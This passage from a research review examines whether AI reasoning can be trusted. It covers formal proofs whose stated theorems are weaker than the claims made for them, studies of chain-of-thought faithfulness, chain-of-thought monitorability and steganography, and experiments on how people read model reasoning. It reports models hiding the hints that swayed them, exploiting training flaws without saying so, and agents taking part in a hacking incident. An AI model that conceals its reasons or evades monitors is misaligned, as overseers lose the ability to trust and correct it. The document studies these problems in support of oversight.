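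Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Without those tests, people could have had a valid proof of a weaker result than the one announced.

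The same question has come up about other formal proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records a dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Critics questioned whether the proof's formal statement accurately expressed the informal one.

Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of what the paper proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily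 have assumed that it did.

Checking proofs with more kernels would not help with any of this. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a small example, a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### Correct proofs and authors who cannot explain them

A machine-checked proof can be correct before anyone understands it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of some of the results.

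Formal proofs can help with that work. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant for getting through a "thick jungle". Like MYCIN's developers, the team was building and repairing a derivation. People have more reason to study a derivation's parts when they are doing that than when they are deciding whether to accept a finished one.

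In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worries that people who write papers this way probably could not answer questions about their results or suggest what to study next, so their talks would be of little use to the audience.

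For the 2027 conference, each submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. AI may help prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter to be visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A rehearsed talk tests comprehension less well than a new question does, because an author could memorize an explanation that an AI wrote. Giving the talk may still show authors how little they understand, as writing explanations did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. The committee calls its policies experiments, and there are no results yet.

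### What is left for a person to check

In the software contract example, the company's lawyer can rely on the solver for steps 3 and 4. The trace also shows that the answer depends on one clause and one letter, which is useful if the contract is 40 pages long. The lawyer still has to compare step 2 with clause 12 and confirm that the company sent the letter on December 1.

The lawyer must also look for premises missing from the trace. Suppose a later amendment requires notice by registered mail and the company sent an email. A system that missed the amendment could translate clause 12 correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Checking the listed premises against their sources would not reveal the error, because the amendment is not among them.

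Finally, the formal question may differ from the one the company cares about. The company asked whether the agreement would end, but it may want to know whether it will owe anything next year, and under another clause it could owe a fee for leaving. The Yang–Mills committee faced a much harder version of this problem when it asked whether the formal theorem was the one that had been announced.

*CPUNeSy* and *Prove What You Can* both score systems against known answers, without human readers, so neither tests whether people can do these checks. The insulin experiment is a reason for caution, since participants who saw a false threshold in a rule did not make significantly better decisions. Unlike the lawyer, though, they had no source text to compare it with.

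Researchers could test whether showing the source text beside each premise helps people check the translation or only makes it look more trustworthy. They would plant mistranslations in some derivations and leave others correct. Half of the participants would see each premise beside its source, and the other half would see only a reference to the source. The researchers would then count the errors each group found and its false alarms.

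## Tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer

A language model can write a valid argument for its answer without having used that argument to reach it. A solver rules out invalid steps, but most people who consult a language model get only the model's text. Many researchers treat that text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that about a quarter of recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

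### Why the text can differ from the computation

Unlike a rule-based program, a language model keeps no log of its operations. It writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose a token, it converts all the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists. The numbers from the last layer determine the next token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

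A model's written reasoning can affect its answer because later tokens depend on earlier ones. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it afterward, as a person uses scratch paper. But each pass through the model's layers also involves computation that never appears in the text, and training that rewards only correct final answers does not push the model to report it.

Suppose a customer asks a language model whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, and mentions that a friend who is a doctor takes both. The model replies that the combination is safe because a low dose for a few days does not affect bleeding. If the model gave this answer because of the remark about the friend, its stated reason did not produce the answer. A pharmacist who corrected the claim about low doses would fix the argument without addressing the cause of the mistake.

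*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful and matches each with a test.

| Kind of unfaithfulness | What happens | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
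| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Delete or alter steps, and see whether the answer changes |
| Steganography | The choice of words carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

A model could pass any one of these tests and fail another. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations while it writes to see when it reaches an answer.

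### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that disputes some conclusions drawn from this work, explains that the answers could not have come from the written reasoning alone, because they changed while the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

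Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which think at length in writing before giving a final answer. When a planted hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to the summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, training models to make better use of their reasoning made their written reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the gains soon leveled off. Models that learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in their training tasks almost never wrote that they were doing so.

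*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The analysis covers the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because only those cases show an influence that the model could report.

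Another language model judged whether the argument in the thinking text depended on the hint. By this measure, faithfulness was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) used for each token accounted for only about 7% of the variation in faithfulness.

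Young also scored the same texts with a second method. It accepted any text containing a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
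| An answer in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the hint acknowledged second least often by one method and most often by the other. Almost all the texts probably mentioned the professor, but the judge counted only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A model might note the opinion, say it will solve the problem itself, and reach the same wrong answer. A careful reader of such a text would notice the hint but be misled about its influence.

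The low figures for the model's own earlier answer may be partly an artifact, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason when a prompt changes. That hint produced only 650 switches in 5,976 attempts, and the sixth hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186. If a similar number of the 650 were accidental, they would make up more than a quarter of the cases, and in those cases there would have been no influence to acknowledge.

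Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. This is likely because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may also have changed in the meantime. The wording of the hint and the choice of judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The position of the hint may matter too, judging by the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026).

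Every hint in Young's study pointed to a wrong answer, so the study may overstate how often models disclose the hints they use. In an earlier study that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An overseer needs to know about helpful hints too, because a model that copies answers from patients' files without disclosing it will fail when a file is wrong.

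### What is missing from the final answer

Users often see only the final answer or a summary of the thinking text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used nearly the same data to compare the thinking text with the final answer. It searched both for words associated with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
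|---|---|
| Thinking text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap varied widely between models. With Step-3.5-Flash, 94.7% of cases had such words only in the thinking text, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

These figures probably overstate how often the models disclosed the hint in their thinking text. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in a text thousands of tokens long. But the search would also have missed a paraphrase such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable".

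The omissions may result from the answer format rather than an attempt at concealment. The prompt asked for one of four options, and a model that replies with a single letter leaves out all its reasons, including good ones. But the effect is the same for someone who relies on the final answer. In more than half of the cases, the clearest sign of a problem was in text they might never see.

### Deleting steps

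A model that mentions a hint may not have used the rest of its written reasoning. To test this, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. The effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task. They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its written reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did.

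*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which later looked for the same pattern in other models, points to a difficulty with this kind of measure. A model that can answer correctly without writing out its reasoning will give the same answer when someone removes that reasoning, so it may look unfaithful simply because it is good at the task.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a finer version of the test to 16 models and up to six tasks. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time. A step's deletion counts as necessary if the answer changes. They also gave the model each step on its own, and counted the step as sufficient if the model still reached its original answer. Their overall score is

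necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

where both figures are averages over all the steps. A score near 1 means that the answer needed the whole chain, and a score near 0 means that the model could do without most of it.

| Model | Necessary steps, film reviews | Sufficient steps, film reviews | Necessary steps, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
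| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

The film review task was to classify each review as positive or negative. Most general-purpose models had few necessary steps on either task. OpenAI's o4-mini was the clear exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of the six tasks. On medical questions, only 24% of its steps were necessary, although it answered all of them correctly.

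Basu and Chakraborty describe three ways models use their written reasoning. In genuine reasoning, writing the steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, writing the steps improves accuracy but individual steps do not matter. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, gained 55 percentage points on mathematics from writing out its reasoning, but only 4% of its steps were necessary. In decoration, writing the steps does not improve accuracy and individual steps do not matter. The same model gained no accuracy from writing out its reasoning on film reviews.

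There are good reasons to doubt that low necessity shows unfaithfulness. One is that several steps may support the same answer. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a review that read "very, very slow", and most of them made the same point, so deleting any one step still leaves others that make it.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a short review. But their inequality implies that *k* is at most 1/0.001 = 1,000, so it could be 2. With two complete routes, no single deletion can change the answer, and necessity is zero.

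The model can also replace what the researchers delete, because it still has the question. Similarly, if someone erased "the patient is on a blood thinner" from the pharmacy program's database and let the program continue, it would apply Rule 1 to warfarin again and restore the fact. Its steps would score zero for necessity, even though its trace is completely faithful.

The results for o4-mini look suspicious for a different reason. Film-review questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time when given a single step. Either it reversed its answer almost every time, which is hard to believe, or it often gave no usable answer and the test counted this as a change. The second explanation would also inflate its measured necessity. Kimi-K2.5's results raise a similar doubt, since it scored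 3% on the reviews when asked to answer without reasoning, far below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also does not give outside users o4-mini's private thinking text, so the test presumably covered only the steps in its visible response.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The evidence is mixed. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as a product of reinforcement learning, yet almost none of its steps on the film reviews were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite Han and colleagues, who found that rewarding correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

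A more convincing result comes from tasks designed for the study. Some reviews contained a single cue, and others contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models that had few necessary steps on other tasks, the share of necessary steps was 3% to 18% with one cue and 28% to 35% with conflicting cues.

### When the model settles on its answer

The third approach uses the model's internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, as they reasoned about multiple-choice questions. At each point in the written reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

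- A probe, which is a small program trained for the purpose, predicted the answer from the model's internal numbers.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- A separate language model read the text so far and reported which answer it had indicated, if any.

If the first two methods identify the final answer long before the reader of the text can, the model has reached an answer that the text does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call the text after that point "performative" because it reads like deliberation even though the answer is already settled.

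The measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose through the text. Zero means that both rose at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU (mostly recall of facts) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, both models usually reached their answer near the start, and much of the remaining text did not change it. Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text matched its internal state at each point almost exactly, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched less well. Larger models also reached their answers to the easier questions sooner, probably because they had already learned more of them.

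The model changed course or announced a sudden insight almost exclusively in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift, so these moments in the text were at least partly genuine. However, the results were inconsistent on whether the shift coincided with the announcement.

The word "performative" may be a little harsh. The researchers told the reader of the text to report no answer unless the text had indicated one, so it was bound to lag behind the probe. A person who recognizes an answer immediately may still check it, and the checking is real even if it rarely changes their mind. The experiment clearly shows that the length of the deliberation is a poor guide to how much the answer needed.

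*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents VERITAS, a method intended to detect unfaithful text automatically. VERITAS translates the model's internal numbers at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write later. It then learns to tell faithful from unfaithful text by comparing how these words change in labeled examples of each. In faithful texts, the words stayed close to the content of the question, and words about checking became more common toward the end. In unfaithful texts, words about explaining and reporting dominated.

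Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on five datasets with two models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful texts that a method identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. With Qwen3, a language model that judged only the written text averaged about 0.58, hardly better than guessing.

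VERITAS is still far from reliable. If 20 of 100 texts are unfaithful and it classifies 74% of each kind correctly, it will flag about 15 unfaithful texts and 21 faithful ones, so most of its flags will be wrong. It also depends on the labels it learned from and on access to internal numbers that companies seldom share.

### One model, five results

Several of these studies included GPT-OSS-120B, which makes it possible to compare the tests on a single model.

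| What the researchers measured | Result for GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| Thinking text depends on the planted hint, according to the judge | 84.9% of cases |
| Thinking text acknowledges the hint, according to Young's second method | 94.7% of cases |
| Final answer contains hint-related words | 0 of 819 cases |
| Deleting a step changes the answer, film reviews | 0.3% of steps |
| Deleting a step changes the answer, mathematics | 10.9% of steps |

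Someone could use these figures to call the model one of the most faithful or one of the least. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests measure different things. A model can disclose a hint in its written reasoning and still include many steps it did not need. Calling a model "85% faithful" therefore means little without specifying the test, the task, the part of the text and the judge.

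### Text that is unfaithful but informative

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful but still informative, in that it helps an overseer learn what they need to know, such as whether the model cheated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued for this distinction in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR agreed that nobody should take everything in the reasoning at face value, but its experiments suggested that the reasoning might contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice.

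METR recommends treating a model's chain of thought as a tool the model uses rather than as a narrative of its reasoning. A model that must plan or remember something over many steps has to keep notes somewhere, and an overseer can learn from those notes even if they don't fully account for its reasoning.

This argument is strongest when the model needed the notes to reach its answer. A reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that the hints in that study were easy to use. A model can notice and copy a suggested answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. A complicated plan to deceive its developers would take many dependent steps, which the model would probably have to write down. METR (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found chain of thought more faithful when the model needed it to complete the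 task. The findings of Boppana and colleagues on easy and hard questions also support this.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

This is less reassuring for someone who wants to check ordinary advice. A capable model can recall whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin without reasoning in writing, and in such cases its written reasoning is least likely to reflect how it got its answer. An overseer can also recognize a deceptive plan in the written reasoning, but a small bias toward a doctor's opinion may not appear there at all.

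One way to measure informativeness is to test whether the text helps people predict what the model will do next. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in a position paper on self-consistency, treat a faithful chain of thought as a kind of self-description, which should agree with the model's behavior on related inputs. If a model writes that it cleared ibuprofen because the dose was low, it should not clear a high dose. Researchers use the same test to measure how well readers understand a text, but here it evaluates the text itself. Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 leading models in a similar way and found that the models' explanations helped predict their behavior.

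### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, acknowledges that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman add that the range of tasks it can complete without any chain of thought has grown considerably. The argument from necessity applies only to tasks the model cannot do without writing, so it now covers fewer cases.

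Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A model would need this ability to mislead a monitor deliberately, though having it does not make the reasoning unfaithful. OpenAI had not seen evidence of steganography.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, includes a score for "unfaithful thinking". An AI investigator put the model through about 4,100 sessions, and an AI judge rated each one. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic defines unfaithful thinking as behavior in the thinking text that would be "importantly surprising" to someone who had seen only the visible output. Like Young's study of final answers, the score therefore compares the thinking text with the visible output, so a model that gave the same false reason in both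 would do well.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None of the three had published results from a set of tests that covered rationalization, scaffolding and steganography. The companies also define and measure faithfulness differently, so readers cannot use their figures to tell whose models are more faithful.

### Derivation traces and chains of thought compared

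| | Derivation trace | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Did the steps cause the answer? | Yes, unless the software has a fault | Sometimes, and more often when the task is hard for the model |
| What is left out? | Missing rules, unused facts and much of the interpreter's procedure | Any influence or computation that the model did not write down |
| Does it give reasons for the steps? | Usually not | Often, but the model may have made them up afterward |
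| How can a reader check it? | Compare each step with its rule, then judge the rule | Judge the argument on its merits, and repeat the question with changes to test faithfulness |

A derivation trace shows more clearly than a language model's written reasoning what caused an answer, because the program reaches the answer by applying the rules that the trace lists. MYCIN's trace shows whether it used Rule 037, so researchers don't need to plant hints to find out. With a language model, even a good average result on such tests leaves individual cases uncertain. If a model acknowledges 85% of the hints that sway it, a reader who finds no mention of a hint still can't rule out that one influenced the answer.

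Derivation traces and language models' written reasoning both leave things out, but the gaps in a derivation trace are more predictable. The pharmacy program always omits facts that no rule used, so a pharmacist can learn to check for kidney disease separately. A language model may mention a professor's opinion in one answer and omit it in the next.

MYCIN's rules lacked reasons, which a chain of thought seems better at giving. A language model can explain that ibuprofen affects platelets and irritates the stomach. But these explanations may be no more connected to the answer than the steps they support. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary, it wrote more steps, an average of 17.6 instead of 12.3, but the share that were necessary barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. The reasons can still be true, and a pharmacist can look them up. If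 they are true, they support the advice, as in Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations, but they don't show how the model reached it.

A person can check a derivation by reading it, and a computer can check whether it is valid, but checking whether a chain of thought is faithful takes an experiment. For a simple one, the customer's pharmacist could ask the question again without the remark about the doctor. If the answer changes, the remark mattered, whatever the written reasoning contains. However, the pharmacist has to suspect the remark first, and a question can contain many details that might have influenced the answer.

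Attaching a solver gives part of the answer the more dependable kind of trace. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a program and a computer runs it, so the result comes from the written steps. But the language model still writes the program through the same hidden computation as before. In the case of the software contract, the solver's trace would show that the system read the deadline backward, but not why.

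## Experiments on people who read a model's written reasoning

A chain of thought that misreports how a model reached its answer could still help a person judge that answer. Several experiments have tested this. Some only asked people how clear or trustworthy the text seemed, while others counted the errors people caught, and the two measures often give different results.

### Short traces built by rule and long ones written by a model

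*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) contains the closest comparison between something like a derivation trace and a chain of thought. The experiment used questions about overlapping dates. In one example, the passage listed a man's jobs, and the question was who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. For each question, a program built a two-step trace from the known solution. The first step named the time relation in the question, here "during". The second quoted the fact that answered it, here that the man worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

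The other three kinds of text came from language models: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, and an explanation written afterward. The researchers recruited 100 people, divided them into four groups of 25, and showed each group five examples of one kind of text. Participants rated the text and how much effort it took to read on five-point scales.

| | Rule-built trace | R1's raw reasoning | Summary | Later explanation |
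|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 4.84 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 4.86 | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 2.31 | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 |

People rated the rule-built traces much easier to follow than R1's reasoning. But the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood, because nobody had to predict an answer or find an error. The rule-built traces were also far shorter, and summaries of R1's reasoning scored nearly as well, so brevity may account for most of the difference.

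Such ratings can be high even when a trace does not record any model's reasoning, as the second row shows. The program wrote those traces from the known solution, but participants still gave them the highest score for explaining why the model reached its conclusion.

Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of text to train smaller language models to imitate both the reasoning and the answer. With one exception, the models trained on R1's raw reasoning gave the most accurate answers, and those trained on the rule-built traces gave the least accurate.

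In a related test, the researchers paired correct answers with deliberately wrong traces. On questions about dates, one small model answered 63.9% correctly after training on the wrong traces and 52.9% after training on the right ones. On a set of web-search questions, it did worse with the wrong traces, answering 20.3% correctly compared with 26.3%. A trace's value for training is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps readers. Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers treat training models and helping readers as separate problems.

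### Formats that people like and formats in which they find errors

Lim and colleagues compared six reasoning formats, and some of their findings are much better supported than others. They recruited participants in university classes. For the error test, they showed each person one problem in all six formats, some of which contained a planted error.

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Would rely on it (1–5) | Preferred it overall (of 50) |
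|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 11 |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 13 |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 11 |
| Reusable template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 7 |

The most convincing result is the large gap between plain text and a plan. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Each person judged each format only once, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit two false alarms in 26 correct traces and five in 24. The preference for plans over plain text was 13 votes to 11.

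Seeing the same problem six times also makes the test easier than ordinary oversight. Someone who has read a correct calculation in one format can spot a different number in the next. The researchers randomized the order, which keeps the repetition from favoring one format, but the repetition probably raised scores overall.

Participants also chose the step that led most directly to the answer. This question had no answer key, so Lim and colleagues measured how much participants agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the majority vote. Plain text scored 0.30, so people still disagreed about which step mattered most in a format where they easily found a planted error.

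A display can also organize the text after the model has written it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to divide DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarize each phase. Readers could open a phase to see the original text. Eighteen participants worked through three problems, one with the raw text and one with each of two displays.

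| | Raw text | Blocks for each phase | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary of the model's strategy (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the text was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct judgments of the model's answer (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The displays made the reasoning easier to describe. However, they summarized each phase and showed its length, so participants could copy much of what the first two rows measure.

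The study in the last row provides almost no evidence about error detection, because the problems were so easy. One problem was to find how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which anyone can do without reading the model's reasoning. Even so, 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the displays to the raw text, and Felder and colleagues found that the blocks significantly reduced the workload people reported.

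The displays may have helped people notice that some of the reasoning contributed little. One participant said that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. Boppana and colleagues used the model's internal numbers to reach a similar conclusion about easy questions.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Most of these tests used errors that a reader could point to in the text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also tested omissions. They showed each of 800 people recruited online a picture, a short scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behavior in the scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they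 would trust the system.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most participants overlooked the missing steps. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but has to think of a missing step without any prompt from the text. The pharmacy program's missing rule about kidneys is hard to notice for the same reason. Some participants may have noticed a gap but thought the step too obvious to state, as people do in conversation.

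Missing steps also seem to be common. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six models and had another model check it. The checker found missing steps in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts, more often than contradictions or invented details.

Models had trouble with missing steps too. One model caught 31% of the missing steps when the researchers asked generally about errors. When they asked specifically about missing premises, it caught 90% but also objected to half of the intact texts. People might respond to a more specific question in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

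Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave lower trust ratings (1.99 on average) than those who missed it (3.12). Intact reasoning was rated 3.23, close to the rating from those who missed the error. This doesn't establish that noticing an error lowered trust, because participants who already disliked the verdict might have looked harder for errors.

The researchers also varied the wording, using "might" and "possibly" in some texts and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but their trust barely changed.

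Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include the intact texts, since they are too low for flawed reasoning alone, where the average was about 58%. Confident wording may simply have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined. That would still leave more real errors unreported, but it would also reduce false alarms.

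### Right and wrong answers to science problems

A flawed step matters most when it leads to a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones on problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves.

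There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The "argument for the answer" was an explanation that a model wrote afterward to defend the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
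| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw R1's reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments both make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but the table supports this only for one-sided arguments.

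The researchers' own measure, false trust, gives a similar result. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and 41.9% for those who saw the reasoning. So the reasoning helped, although its readers still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the two-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Each acceptance figure comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

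Raw reasoning surprisingly helped people who mostly could not solve the problems, and their ratings of helpfulness suggest why. Participants said that 43.5% of the raw traces did not help them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces, and two-thirds of their judgments were correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct.

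A confusing trace may therefore have warned participants that the answer might be wrong. A polished defense written after the answer removes this warning. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful, the highest figure for any format. This is only a possible explanation, since participants may have decided to reject an answer first and called its trace unhelpful for that reason. If it is right, designers who edit the reasoning until users like it could make wrong answers harder to spot.

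### What the reader knows and the model does not

An overseer often has information that the model lacks. In the pharmacy example, the customer might mention kidney disease at the counter. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reading a model's reasoning discourages people from using such information.

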